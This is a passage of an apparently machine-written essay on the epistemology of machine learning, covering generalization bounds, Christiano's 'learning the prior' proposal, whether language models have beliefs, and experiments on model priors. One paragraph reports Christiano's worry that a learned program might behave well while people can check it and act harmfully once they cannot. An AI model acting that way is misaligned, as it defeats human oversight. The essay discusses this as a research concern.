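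This is good evidence that the bias causes the success in these small networks, and it suggests a better guarantee. Mingard and colleagues replace the number of hypotheses with the probability p that a network with random parameters fits all m training examples. The error rate is then at most about ln(1/p) ÷ m. With 64 examples, if all functions are equally probable, p is 2⁻⁶⁴ and the limit is a useless 69 percent. If the bias raises p to 2⁻¹⁰, the limit falls to 11 percent. Any prior that gave the examples the same probability would have the same limit, whether or not people found it natural.

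*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out that a preference for simplicity helps only if the truth is simple in the same sense, and that it would probably do harm with more random data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes research that traces this preference to the ReLU activation function, a standard component of networks. That research found that networks with this component are nearly ideal for classifying images but not for learning from tables of data.

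Researchers also disagree about how fundamental this kind of simplicity is. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, gives every computer program a prior probability that shrinks exponentially with its length. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the ordinary practice of keeping a network's parameters small already amounts to a very strong preference for functions that short programs can compute. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) questions whether treating the prior found by Mingard and colleagues as a stand-in for Solomonoff's is useful or even meaningful. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* points out that the classical theory has a proof connecting the simplicity of a *set* of hypotheses with good prediction, while the newer explanations appeal to the simplicity of individual trained models and have no such proof. The limit based on p doesn't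 fill this gap, since a complicated prior would give the same limit if it made the examples just as probable.

We have a partial explanation of why networks often generalize well, but no reason to think that they must, or that they will generalize the way people would.

### Christiano's proposal to use the human prior

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* illustrates the difference with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photos stands on snow, but some huskies in the new photos are on grass. Two hypotheses fit the labels equally well: that huskies are large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves, and that a photo shows a husky if its bottom half has a lot of white pixels. People prefer the first, but a network probably doesn't.

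The post explains Paul Christiano's idea, from *Learning the prior* (2020), for making models generalize from a human prior. Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued that ordinary training relies on a "somewhat strange prior", which depends on details such as which network the training procedure finds most easily, so networks need too much data and may generalize in ways we wouldn't want.

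Christiano also worried that a learner with a poor prior might end up with a program that contains a better prior of its own. Suppose that a learner prefers short programs but has to write them in a language that repeats every character ten times. A rule that takes 1,000 characters in a better language takes 10,000 in this one. If a translator for the better language takes 2,000 characters, then writing the translator followed by the rule takes only 3,000. Christiano feared that a program with its own prior might also have goals, predict accurately while people could check its predictions, and do something harmful once they couldn't.

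The proposal is to give the system a good prior from the start. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. People judge how plausible various background texts are. They also judge how probable each answer to a question would be if a given text were true.
2. Networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgement, so that people don't have to make millions of them.
3. A search looks for the text Z with the highest value of log(prior probability of Z) + the sum of log(probability of each known answer, given Z).
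4. People use the winning text to answer a sample of the new questions, and a network learns to answer the rest as they would.

The score in step 3 is the Bayesian rule in logarithms, with people supplying the prior. Suppose they give the text about fluffy dogs a prior probability of 1 in 100 and the text about white pixels 1 in 100,000. If both texts give every correct label a probability of 0.9, the text about dogs scores higher however many photos there are. But strong evidence can outweigh the prior. If the text about white pixels gave every correct label a probability of 0.99 instead, it would score higher after 73 photos. People judge one photo at a time, so nobody has to study the whole collection.

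A commenter on the post asked whether the networks that imitate people would reintroduce the strange prior. Christiano replied that these networks only have to handle questions from the same source as their training examples, which is where networks work well. People do the work of generalizing from snow to grass. This arrangement meets the main condition of the learning guarantee, but the guarantee covers only average performance. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that a model could give a catastrophic answer very rarely. A model that does so once in 10,000 questions, on average, has a 90 percent chance of getting through 1,000 training questions without a catastrophic answer, but a 63 percent chance of giving at least one in the next 10,000. Christiano agreed that preventing such rare failures would take some other method.

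In practice, searching through long texts may also be much harder than training a network, and a text that people can read may leave out most of what a network can learn. *Imitative Generalisation* notes that describing every breed of dog in words is hard, and explaining how proteins fold is much harder. It suggests replacing the text with a network that has notes on what its parts do. But the notes could be wrong. If a part that detects snow were marked "husky", the network would fit the labelled photos just as well, so people would have to notice that ears and fur don't affect that part.

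Christiano wanted the system to be able to go beyond what people can work out unaided. The background text might be as long as a library, with two models debating what it implies and quoting short passages to a human judge. The standard would then be closer to what people would accept with a great deal of help, much as Berry suggests that acceptable priors may be those we would keep after reflection. But Christiano's reason for using human judgement is practical, and a reliabilist could accept it. If people are right about huskies on grass more often than networks are, their prior is more reliable for that purpose. But if networks turned out to predict protein folding better than people do, a reliabilist would have no reason to make them generalize as we do.

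Christiano later became less optimistic. In the comments on the post, he wrote that a text able to compete with a network would probably have to look a lot like the network's parameters, and that the proposal might only restate the original problem. *Imitative Generalisation* calls the idea a research proposal rather than an algorithm. *notes on learning the prior*, written to explain Geoffrey Irving's objections, treats it as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan.

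## Whether a model's own states can be justified

A learning method can have a guaranteed error rate without believing anything. Thermometers have error rates too, but nobody asks whether they are justified. Before asking whether a model is justified as well as accurate, we need to know whether it has beliefs.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish being irrational from being arational. They are asking about the internal states behind a system's behaviour, whereas computer scientists sometimes call a system rational if it simply does what it is supposed to do. Someone who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't is irrational, because she falls short of a standard that applies to her. A toaster is arational, because no such standard applies to it. Similarly, if a model has no beliefs, its states are neither justified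 nor unjustified.

### Do a model's states aim at truth?

One quick argument that models have beliefs is that they know Paris is the capital of France, and whoever knows something believes it. Hofweber and colleagues reply that a model might carry information the way tracks in the snow do. We can learn about the local wildlife from the tracks, though the snow knows nothing about wildlife.

They grant that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether any of these states are beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, but some other representations are not. If I imagine that I am the head chef of a French restaurant when I am not, I haven't made a mistake. Believing it would be a mistake, even if the belief made me a more confident cook.

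Pre-training adjusts a network until its probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) match the text it learns from. An internal state functions properly if it helps with this. Representing the world correctly may help, but a simpler, false representation would not be defective if it predicted the text better. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a purely pre-trained model has no beliefs, even if it contains a detailed model of the world.

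Most people use models that have had further training, often on human ratings of their answers. If the raters reward truthful answers, producing truths becomes part of what the internal states are for, and the states can become beliefs. Connecting a model to a camera might have the same effect, and so might training it on text that someone selected for being true. Text that only happens to be true isn't enough, because the argument depends on what the states are supposed to do. Raters reward what they believe to be true, which Hofweber and colleagues admit is a weaker connection to the truth. But they point out that philosophers have similar worries about whether perception connects us to the truth or only to how things appear.

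*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a similar argument by Mollo and Millière that training on human preferences can select internal states for factual accuracy.

The argument about pre-training may prove too much. Natural selection favoured brains that helped their owners to reproduce. If the standard for a state depended only on what the process that shaped it was selecting for, human beliefs would be judged by whether they aided reproduction, not by whether they were true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses this comparison against the cruder argument that a model can't track the truth because it only predicts text. We track the truth about some things because doing so helped our ancestors, and a network might track it because that helps with prediction. Hofweber and colleagues can accept this, but they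 still have to explain why truth became the standard for our states and not for the network's. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, *Philosophy of AI*, 2026) suggests that training a network to predict text can select for states that track the world. If that is right, a pre-trained model may be closer to having beliefs than Hofweber and colleagues allow.

### Reading credences off token probabilities

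A Bayesian also needs to know how strongly a model believes something. A network assigns probabilities to which token comes next, not to whether a proposition is true. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two kinds of probability by looking at how the model would respond to the question "Is it the case that p?" They call this link the Minimal Assent Connection.

Suppose we ask whether Lake Superior covers a larger area than Lake Victoria, and the model's probabilities are as follows.

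| Response | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.42 |
| Another way of agreeing, such as "Indeed" | 0.14 |
| "No" | 0.20 |
| Another way of disagreeing | 0.04 |
| Anything else, such as declining to answer | 0.20 |

If we took the probability of "yes" as the credence, we would ignore the other ways of agreeing. Including them gives 0.56, but this is still too low, because a fifth of the probability goes to responses that take no side. Hofweber and colleagues therefore leave those out:

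credence in p = probability of agreeing ÷ (probability of agreeing + probability of disagreeing)

The model's credence is 0.56 ÷ 0.80, or 0.7. Counting only "yes" and "no" gives about 0.68, which may be close enough in practice. Hofweber and colleagues don't count responses such as "I am certain that it is" as agreement. We may want to check whether a model's expressions of certainty match its credences, and that check would be partly circular if those expressions helped define the credences.

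*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, considers similar rules for getting from the probability of "yes" to a credence. According to Millière and Buckner, Keeling and Street think that no such rule reliably turns the probability of a word into a credence in a proposition. They also reject measuring credence by asking a question many times and counting the answers, because the count depends on settings that users can change. One setting, temperature, controls how strongly the system favours the more probable tokens. If "yes" is three times as probable as "no", halving the temperature makes it nine times as probable. The share of "yes" among the yes-or-no answers then rises from 75 to 90 percent, though nothing inside the network has changed.

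The formula also gives a number for purely pre-trained models, which have no beliefs if Hofweber and colleagues are right. For such a model, 0.7 reflects only how text tends to continue after a question of this kind. So the formula can measure a model's credences if it has any, but can't show that it has them. The formula also doesn't work for a model that lies, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, because it measures only what the model is likely to answer.

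### Looking for beliefs inside the network

Economists measure people's credences by offering them bets, but a model can't collect winnings and may have no desire for them. Researchers can, however, inspect and alter every number inside a network, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs there. They propose four conditions for counting an internal state as a belief, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

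A belief-like state should be accurate on questions that we expect the model to get right. It should be coherent, so that rewording a sentence makes no difference and negating it reverses the result. It should be uniform, so that the same method of reading it works for statements about cities and statements about numbers. The model should also use the state, so that its output changes accordingly if researchers change the state from "true" to "false".

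Early attempts to find such states used probes, small programs that learn to tell from a network's internal activity whether a sentence is true. Azaria and Mitchell's probes were right more than 80 percent of the time about common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes had apparently detected something other than truth that correlates with it in simple sentences. Marks and Tegmark found that networks seem to represent truth differently even in closely related groups of sentences, such as positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against uniformity that better methods of reading networks might overturn.

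They considered requiring that a model's beliefs be reasonable instead of accurate, but decided that reasonableness is too hard to test. If we attribute beliefs only to models that are right about settled facts, we can't ask whether a believer that is wrong about everything could be justified, because we will never find one. But a model can meet this condition and still be badly wrong about questions whose answers we don't yet know.

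Goldstein and Levinstein think there is a strong case that language models at least represent the world. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers used probes to identify what was on each square, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. When they changed the network's record of a square, its predicted moves changed to match. But other researchers suggest that the network predicts moves using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones.

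Beliefs also have to combine with desires to produce action, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider it open whether models' behaviour fits that pattern. Coding agents are evidence that it does, because they make plans, test the results and revise the plans that fail. However, users set these agents' goals. Goldstein and Levinstein add that the agents keep no memory between sessions and that their behaviour may come from a patchwork of competing influences.

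### The case against model beliefs

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, because a slight change in a question can produce a very different answer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports the same problem, and also that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If someone called Lake Superior the larger of two lakes only when we phrased the question in a certain way, we would doubt that she had any opinion about their sizes.

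Goldstein and Levinstein take two replies seriously. The first is that each conversation involves a separate believer, which is consistent while the conversation lasts. We would then be able to assess only the belief held in a particular conversation, not "the model's" belief about the lake. The second is that one stable believer tells different users what they want to hear. In that case, a model's answers are poor evidence of what it believes, and so is a credence that we calculate from them.

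The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if the believer can give it up in response to strong counterevidence. This seems to be a problem for models, since their parameters don't change after training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can change its answers in response to new information during a conversation. The model may therefore have temporary beliefs, even if the information stored in its parameters doesn't amount to belief.

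*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) offers evidence that beliefs become easier to attribute as models improve. Attributing a single underlying set of beliefs to a model predicted the varied outputs of highly capable models well, but wasn't clearly a useful way to describe early ones. The paper acknowledges that a sceptic could accept these results and still deny that the models believe anything. Philosophers who follow Daniel Dennett would find that denial hard to understand, because they hold that a system has beliefs to the extent that attributing them predicts what it does. Others want to see an inner state with the right role, and the evidence from probes doesn't yet show one.

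The sceptic hasn't been refuted, but it is reasonable to ask whether a capable model's beliefs are justified, at least within one conversation. A sceptic could also follow Ma and Valton (2023), who define belief in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* by what it does rather than what it is made of. They suspect that if current systems turn out to have only "belief-like states", most of what they say about AI belief will still apply with little change. We could assess such states in the same way, as long as we remember that we are extending the word "justified" to something new.

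### Reliabilism and a model's beliefs

Two hypothetical models predict from satellite photographs whether a field will produce a good harvest. Both tend to generalize from patterns along the edges of fields, which people find absurd and would still find absurd after long reflection. One model predicts correctly for 90 percent of fields and the other for 60 percent. Human experts, who judge by the colour of the crop, predict correctly for 75 percent.

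Nothing in Goldman's theory restricts it to human beings. If justification requires a success rate of 70 percent, the more accurate model's beliefs are justified, the less accurate model's are not, and it doesn't matter that both ways of generalizing are strange. (If the threshold depends on ability, as Beddor suggests, the less accurate model could be justified too, provided that it couldn't have done better.)

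The more accurate model may still be in the position of Norman, the clairvoyant. If it has also learned from human writing, its training text included plenty of evidence that the edges of a field are unrelated to the harvest. Unless it also has evidence of its own success, it seems to have good reason to distrust its predictions. Reliabilists who think Norman's counterevidence makes him unjustified should then say the same about the model. A network that processes only photographs has no such counterevidence, so it is more like Baby Norman.

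Researchers can also carry out some of the thought experiments about reliabilism on models. Engineers can edit a network's parameters to give it a particular belief, much as the surgeon did to Truetemp. Hofweber and colleagues say such a change isn't a rational process for the model, because it comes from outside and isn't a response to reasons. Lyons requires basic beliefs to come from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, so he could accept what a network learned in training and reject what the engineers inserted. A reliabilist without this requirement would ask how often beliefs inserted this way are true.

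Herrmann and Levinstein point out that we control a model's evidence through its training data and prompts, so we could play the demon and trick it into terrible beliefs. Suppose a model reads a hundred forged reports and concludes that a bridge has collapsed. If this is a rare attack on a model that usually reads genuine reports, its way of forming beliefs is still reliable. If somebody built it to read only forgeries, it raises the same problem for reliabilism as Renée, whose reasoning seems faultless even though it never leads to the truth.

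### Three ways to apply sentimentalism

A sentimentalist should first check whether the strange belief really depends on a strange prior. Suppose that people start with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the field-edge pattern, while the model starts with even odds. If the data favour the pattern by 100,000 to 1, a person who could process all the data should end up with odds of 100 to 1 in its favour, a credence of 0.99. Human priors then support the model's conclusion too. But if the data favour the pattern by only 10 to 1, the person's credence should be about 0.01 and the model's about 0.91, so the model's confidence does depend on its prior.

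One could describe such a model in three ways. Its belief may be unjustified, because it doesn't start from priors that people find acceptable. It may have what Berry calls justification*, a counterpart of justification defined by the model's own priors. Or the human standard may not apply to the model at all, so that its belief is neither justified nor unjustified.

Berry treats "justified" as rigid, so our standard also covers thinkers whose psychology is very different from ours. Berry's text therefore doesn't support the idea that the standard fails to apply to them. The comparison with "edible" supports the same reading, since we can correctly say that petrol isn't edible even though engines run on it.

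The other two descriptions are compatible, and the twin-earth case supports using both. The chemist on twin earth is right to call the belief in atoms "justified", though it isn't yet justified in our sense. By the same reasoning, the model's belief is unjustified in our sense and may be justified* in its own. This is an inference from what Berry says about people and aliens, and Berry doesn't apply it to models. The inference is weaker for an inaccurate model, because Berry mentions justification* only for aliens whose priors are as good a guide to the truth as ours.

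| | Reliabilism, with a threshold of 70% | Sentimentalism, in our sense | Sentimentalism, in the model's sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that is right 90% of the time | Justified, unless it has counterevidence | Unjustified | Justified* |
| Model that is right 60% of the time | Unjustified | Unjustified | Depends on the version |

On the simple version of sentimentalism, even the less accurate model has justification*, because its beliefs follow from the priors it is inclined to use. If we instead remove the parts of its bias that mislead it, as Berry suggests for people, beliefs that depend on those parts lose their justification*.

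In our own sense of the word, then, both models are unjustified, although one is right far more often. Berry can add that the accurate model is the better guide to the truth, but that is a separate judgment from whether it is justified. A reliabilist can distinguish the models by justification alone. This seems an advantage when we assess the model's own beliefs, because the usual reason for preferring human priors is that we have to reason with them, and the model doesn't.

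The people of twin earth have their own word, whose meaning depends on their own priors, whereas a language model learned the word "justified" from us. If its output describes its belief about the harvest as justified, the word presumably has our meaning, and on Berry's account the statement is false. The belief might have justification*, but the model would have no word for this unless it or someone else introduced one. Such a word might be useful to copies of the same model, since they share their priors more exactly than people do.

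### Does coherence bind every believer?

The two accounts disagree about alien priors, but a model could also go wrong by having inconsistent credences. Suppose the model with a credence of 0.7 that Lake Superior is larger than Lake Victoria also has a credence of 0.5 that it is not, so that the two add up to 1.2 instead of 1. We can measure each credence's error by its squared distance from the truth, as Beddor does, and add the two errors.

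| Credences in "larger" and "not larger" | Error if Superior is larger | Error if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The coherent credences in the second row are closer to the truth whichever lake is larger. James Joyce proved in 1998 that for every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth whatever the world is like. The proof assumes nothing about human psychology, so it gives anyone who wants accurate credences a reason to be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that coherence norms apply to models fine-tuned for truthfulness just as they apply to us.

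Norms of coherence don't apply to purely pre-trained models. People contradict one another, so a network trained on their writing may predict it best by giving high probabilities to incompatible answers. Credences of 0.7 and 0.5 in two such answers would then not be a fault. The models that people actually use have learned from contradictory text and then been trained to be truthful, so their incoherence is hard to interpret. It may be a fault in their beliefs or a result of predicting text accurately. Hofweber and colleagues suggest separating the two by training models from scratch on text whose consistency researchers can control.

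They are more cautious about norms for changing one's mind. Conditionalization requires evidence, and they think it is unclear what counts as evidence for a system that doesn't perceive anything. The text a model reads in a conversation seems an obvious candidate. Goldstein and Levinstein cite research in which GPT-2, an early language model, learned from examples in its prompt much as a Bayesian would. But even if no norm governs how a model's beliefs should change, the resulting beliefs should still be coherent, including when engineers edit one of them and the model has no part in the change.

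Coherence can't replace process reliability or human priors as the standard of justified belief. Ira is perfectly coherent in his certainty that the moon is made of cheese, and a model with alien priors could be more coherent than any human. An incoherent believer can also be much more accurate than a coherent one. Lake Superior is in fact the larger lake, so credences of 0.95 that it is larger and 0.1 that it isn't have a total squared error of about 0.01, while coherent credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have one of 0.5.

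Both accounts can accept coherence as an ideal. Beddor derives it from reliability, and Berry assumes that acceptable priors obey the laws of probability. But full coherence requires at least as much confidence in Fermat's Last Theorem as in the axioms that imply it, and nobody in 1900 was in a position to see that they imply it. On Berry's view of proof, the steps a thinker may take without further argument depend on what thinkers of that kind find obvious. So people and models may share the same ideal even if we can fairly criticize them for different lapses. A mathematician in 1900 who doubted the theorem did nothing wrong, but the same doubt would be a mistake in a model to which the theorem was as obvious as 0 + 1 = 1.

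## Experiments comparing the priors of models and people

The two models that judged harvests by the edges of fields were imaginary, but researchers need experiments to find out whether real models' expectations differ from ours and whether a difference makes them less accurate. Similarity to people doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model can share our mistakes, and a model that differs from us can be right more often. Nearly all the experiments use trained models, so "prior" here means what a model or an adult expects after a great deal of learning, not an ur-prior.

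### Recovering a prior from a chain of guesses

Few people could write down their prior for how long men live, so psychologists infer such priors with a method called iterated learning. Suppose each learner in a line thinks the balls in a bag are either three-quarters red or three-quarters blue, and starts with a credence of 0.8 that they are mostly red. The first learner guesses "mostly blue". We draw a ball from a mostly blue bag and show it to the second learner, who conditionalizes on its colour and then guesses at random, with probabilities equal to the new credences. We show the third learner a ball from a bag that fits the second learner's guess, and so on down the line.

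The probability of the guess "mostly red" is 0 for the first learner, 0.66 for the second, 0.78 for the third and 0.80 for the fourth. If the first learner had guessed "mostly red", the probabilities would have been 1, 0.84, 0.81 and 0.80. The first guess soon stops mattering, and the probabilities settle on the prior. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved that this happens quite generally when learners share a prior and choose their guesses in this way.

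Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, used such chains to study everyday knowledge. Each of 35 people from two universities played all the learners in their own chains. They estimated, for example, how long a 39-year-old man would live. A computer then picked a new age at random between 0 and their answer, and they estimated again. After at most four rounds, the starting age made no detectable difference. For six quantities, including lifespans, baking times and the lengths of poems, the researchers compared the later answers with those of an ideal Bayesian who knew the true distributions. The average agreement was 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

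This result counted against a rival theory that each person remembers only about two examples of each thing. If that were true, each person would soon have given the same number every time, but people didn't. Their priors on these subjects were therefore detailed and fairly reliable, although people misjudged how much film earnings and the reigns of Pharaohs vary.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, about the same six quantities in 100 chains of 12 rounds. The most common answers matched people's, but Zhu and Griffiths had to judge the match by eye because the human data were available only as published graphs. The clearest difference was that GPT-4 predicted the Pharaohs' reigns more realistically than people, who overestimate them because they apply modern lifespans to ancient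 Egypt.

Here the model's expectations differ from ours and are more reliable, at least about Egypt. The difference seems to come from evidence, and a person who had read as much Egyptian history would presumably expect shorter reigns too, so a sentimentalist has no reason to object.

Zhu and Griffiths also recovered GPT-4's prior about causes, using a story about proteins that switch genes on or off, and tested whether it predicted GPT-4's answers to new questions. For proteins that switch genes on, the recovered prior's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the answers, compared with 0.85 for a uniform prior, which treats all causal strengths as equally likely. For proteins that switch genes off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the uniform prior had a slightly smaller typical error. GPT-4's recovered prior looks like people's on a graph, but it predicted the answers little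 better than the uniform prior did.

### When the chain creates the prior

In another test, GPT-4 read the results of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. A program then simulated ten flips of a coin whose chance of heads matched that prediction, and GPT-4 read those results in the next round. Over successive rounds, the predictions drifted towards all heads or all tails, much as people's estimates do when they judge how often each of two words names an object. A prior favouring these extremes would be strange for coins, since hardly anyone expects a coin to land the same way every time.

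Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation. A model without prior expectations about coins could just repeat the proportion of heads in its input. After seven heads in ten flips, it would predict 70 in 100. The next ten simulated flips may include eight heads, so it would then predict 80. If a round ever produces ten heads, the model predicts 100 and every later flip is heads. Likewise, if a round produces no heads, every later flip is tails. Every chain of rounds ends at one of these extremes, and 70 percent of those that start with seven heads end at all heads. Cui and Yu call the result a "false prior" because the procedure created it.

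One proposed check is whether the final distribution depends on the starting point, which it should not do if the chain has found a prior. For GPT-4o-mini it did, as the explanation predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku passed the check, but their guesses clustered around one half instead of at the extremes. GPT-4o ended at all heads from every starting point, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads. Passing the check therefore doesn't guarantee that the result is a belief about coins. In chains about lifespans, all six models reached much the same distribution wherever they started.

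Cui and Yu did not test GPT-4, so its prior about coins is in doubt but not refuted. A person who only repeated the observed proportions would produce the same pattern, so the human result is also harder to interpret. A model that repeats the observed proportion resembles GPT-o1-mini, whose answers in the number game fitted a rule without priors better than a Bayesian one.

The method also requires the learner and the experimenter to make the same assumptions about how the data are generated. The lifespan chains recover a prior only if the model treats a man as equally likely to be encountered at every age in his lifespan. If it assumes that people who ask about life insurance are mostly middle-aged, the chain will settle on a different distribution. The prior a model states when asked directly may not be the one it uses. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a way to check this by inferring which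 prior would have produced the model's predictions.

### Shared with people or copied from them?

GPT-4 may expect men to live about as long as people expect because it learned from the facts about lifespans in its training text, or from people's remarks and guesses about them. The text may even have included the psychology papers whose experiments Zhu and Griffiths were repeating. Or something in the network may favour the same expectations as a human brain. The chains don't show which explanation is right, and Zhu and Griffiths say that it remains unclear how models acquire human-like priors from human text. GPT-4 did not repeat the popular mistake about the Pharaohs, which is weak evidence that it learned from facts rather than guesses.

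They nevertheless suggest using models' priors as stand-ins for human priors that nobody has measured, such as when people expect a colony on Mars (GPT-4's median was 2050). This would help a sentimentalist, who needs to know what people find compelling. But GPT-4's prior about the Pharaohs was more accurate than people's, so a researcher who used it as a stand-in would have been wrong about what people believe.

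Language learning gives another reason to doubt that models and people start with similar priors. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) notes that a child becomes fluent after tens of millions of words, while a modern model trains on tens of trillions. It attributes this gap to their different priors. A child expects the kinds of pattern found in human languages, whereas a network's built-in preferences are general, such as a preference for smoothness. If that is right, a trained model's human-like expectations about grammar come mostly from its training text. The paper pre-trains a model only on artificial, non-linguistic samples and then tests whether it can predict natural language from context. This design is cleaner because no human writing has shaped the model's priors before the test.

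Researchers can also run iterated learning by training each generation of a model on text that the previous one produced. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), the language had more regular word forms and less varied constructions after ten generations. The change closely followed a curve from research on people (an R² of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit). According to the paper, this suggests that models and people share a preference for simplicity, but leaves open whether their biases are the same.

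Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people and language models can give similar answers through processes that differ at every stage of judgement. For example, a person hears the anger in a threat, while a language model may have only the transcript. They also claim that language models form no beliefs and no models of the world, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments on Othello-GPT in the previous section. Their narrower point about processes still matters to both accounts of justification, because if a model gives the same answers as people for different reasons, its agreement with us on the questions we have tested is only weak evidence that it will agree with us on others.

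### Do models respond to evidence as they should?

A reasonable prior is of little use to a person or model that updates it badly. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of accompanying text and asked how confident they were in their answers. By Bayesian norms, supporting evidence should raise confidence in a hypothesis, contrary evidence should lower it and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. Some of the results for science questions follow.

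| Accompanying text | GPT-3.5-turbo: confidence | Correct | GPT-4o: confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 67% | 0.93 | 73% |
| Supporting passage | 0.94 | 84% | 0.99 | 92% |
| Passage with false statements | 0.83 | 57% | 0.88 | 68% |
| Passage about another question | 0.71 | 53% | 0.86 | 70% |

GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o both became more confident when they had good evidence. But an irrelevant passage lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence more than a false one did, and it also made the model less accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy changed by only three percentage points, or six of its 200 questions.

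Losing confidence may not have been a mistake. If a teacher gives you a passage with a question, you assume the passage bears on the answer, and if you can't see how, you may reasonably wonder whether you have misunderstood. Text from a completely different subject affected the models less, which fits this explanation. Kim and colleagues interpret the same result as showing that such text distracts models less. Whatever the explanation, GPT-3.5-turbo was less reliable when stray text was present, as it often is.

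The confidence scores are also hard to interpret because they apply to whichever answer the model gives, and that answer may change with the evidence. On school arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5-turbo was right 8 percent of the time without any working and reported an average confidence of 0.74. When it received false working, it was right 2 percent of the time and its confidence rose to 0.93. It may have followed the working to a new answer and lost most of its confidence in the old one, as it should have if it had good reason to trust the working. A strict test would measure confidence in the same answer with and without the evidence.

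Kim and colleagues included no human participants, so their experiment compares models only with an ideal. Both models are also several generations old.

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase and colleagues (2024) tracked particular hypotheses and avoided the problem of human text by constructing the training data themselves. They trained a small language model, with 83 million parameters, on formulaic sentences about 100,000 facts. Some facts made others likely; for instance, someone who had attended a school of architecture was probably an architect. A separate Bayesian program calculated what a rational reader of the same sentences should believe.

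They then edited the model's parameters to give it new facts. One edit changed where a woman called Grace Stone Coates had studied, which in this invented world should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned where she had studied but didn't change its answer about her occupation. Across all the edits that should have changed a related answer, the model gave the new fact correctly every time but the related one only 1 percent of the time. Before the edits, it had been right about the related facts 97 percent of the time. It didn't even reliably accept a new sentence with the words "is true" added.

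The model's expectations were therefore good until someone changed them. A reliabilist who looked only at its answers before the edit would have missed that the process for revising its expectations was extremely unreliable. But the failure may lie in the editing method, which does little more than make one sentence more probable. As Hofweber and colleagues pointed out, an outside edit isn't a response to reasons. Hase and colleagues add that a larger model might do better.

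Their Bayesian standard also has its own prior. The program estimates each fact with Carnap's formula, setting λ equal to the number of possible answers. This choice hardly affects these results, because most edits had the weight of many observations, but the laws of probability don't dictate it. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to decide which Bayesian reasoner a model should imitate.

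### Learning from images that look mislabelled

Image recognition provides striking evidence of a difference between models and people. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a network misclassify it, often with a change too faint for people to see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the altered images contain real information, whereas many researchers had regarded such errors as random flaws.

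Researchers took photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories, altered each one so that a trained network put it in a different category, and relabelled it with that category. A photograph that still looks like a cat to people might now be labelled "deer". They then trained a new network only on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs it had never seen.

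| Training images | Correct on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% |
| Altered, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered, with each category always getting the same wrong label | 43.7% |

Guessing would give 10 percent. The last row is especially surprising because, when all cats have the label "deer", a network that learned to recognize cats by their ears and whiskers would call every ordinary cat a deer and do worse than guessing. The network must have learned mostly from the faint alterations, and the patterns in them must also occur in ordinary photographs of deer.

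Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features. They predict the right label in ordinary images, but a small alteration can make them point to the wrong one. Eric Wallace objected that the labels came from a network trained on correct data, so its knowledge had leaked into the second network. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that it could have leaked only through the patterns people can't see. (This isn't quite true of the random labels, through which a little visible information can leak, but in the last row the visible information points the wrong way.)

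Other errors do seem to be mere flaws. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with mislabelled images and also got good results. They then looked for alterations that exploit the quirks of a single network by training four more networks in the same way from different random starting points. If an alteration also affects those four, the altered image probably contains a pattern from the data. Otherwise, they call the image an adversarial bug.

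The researchers then slightly cropped, rotated and recoloured the adversarial images. Ordinary adversarial images kept their false labels 95 percent of the time, but about 86 percent of those designed to fool only one network went back to their original labels. Very weak attacks often relied on bugs, while stronger ones mostly used patterns from the data. An adversarial error alone therefore does not show that a network can detect useful patterns that people cannot.

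### Real patterns, noise and artefacts

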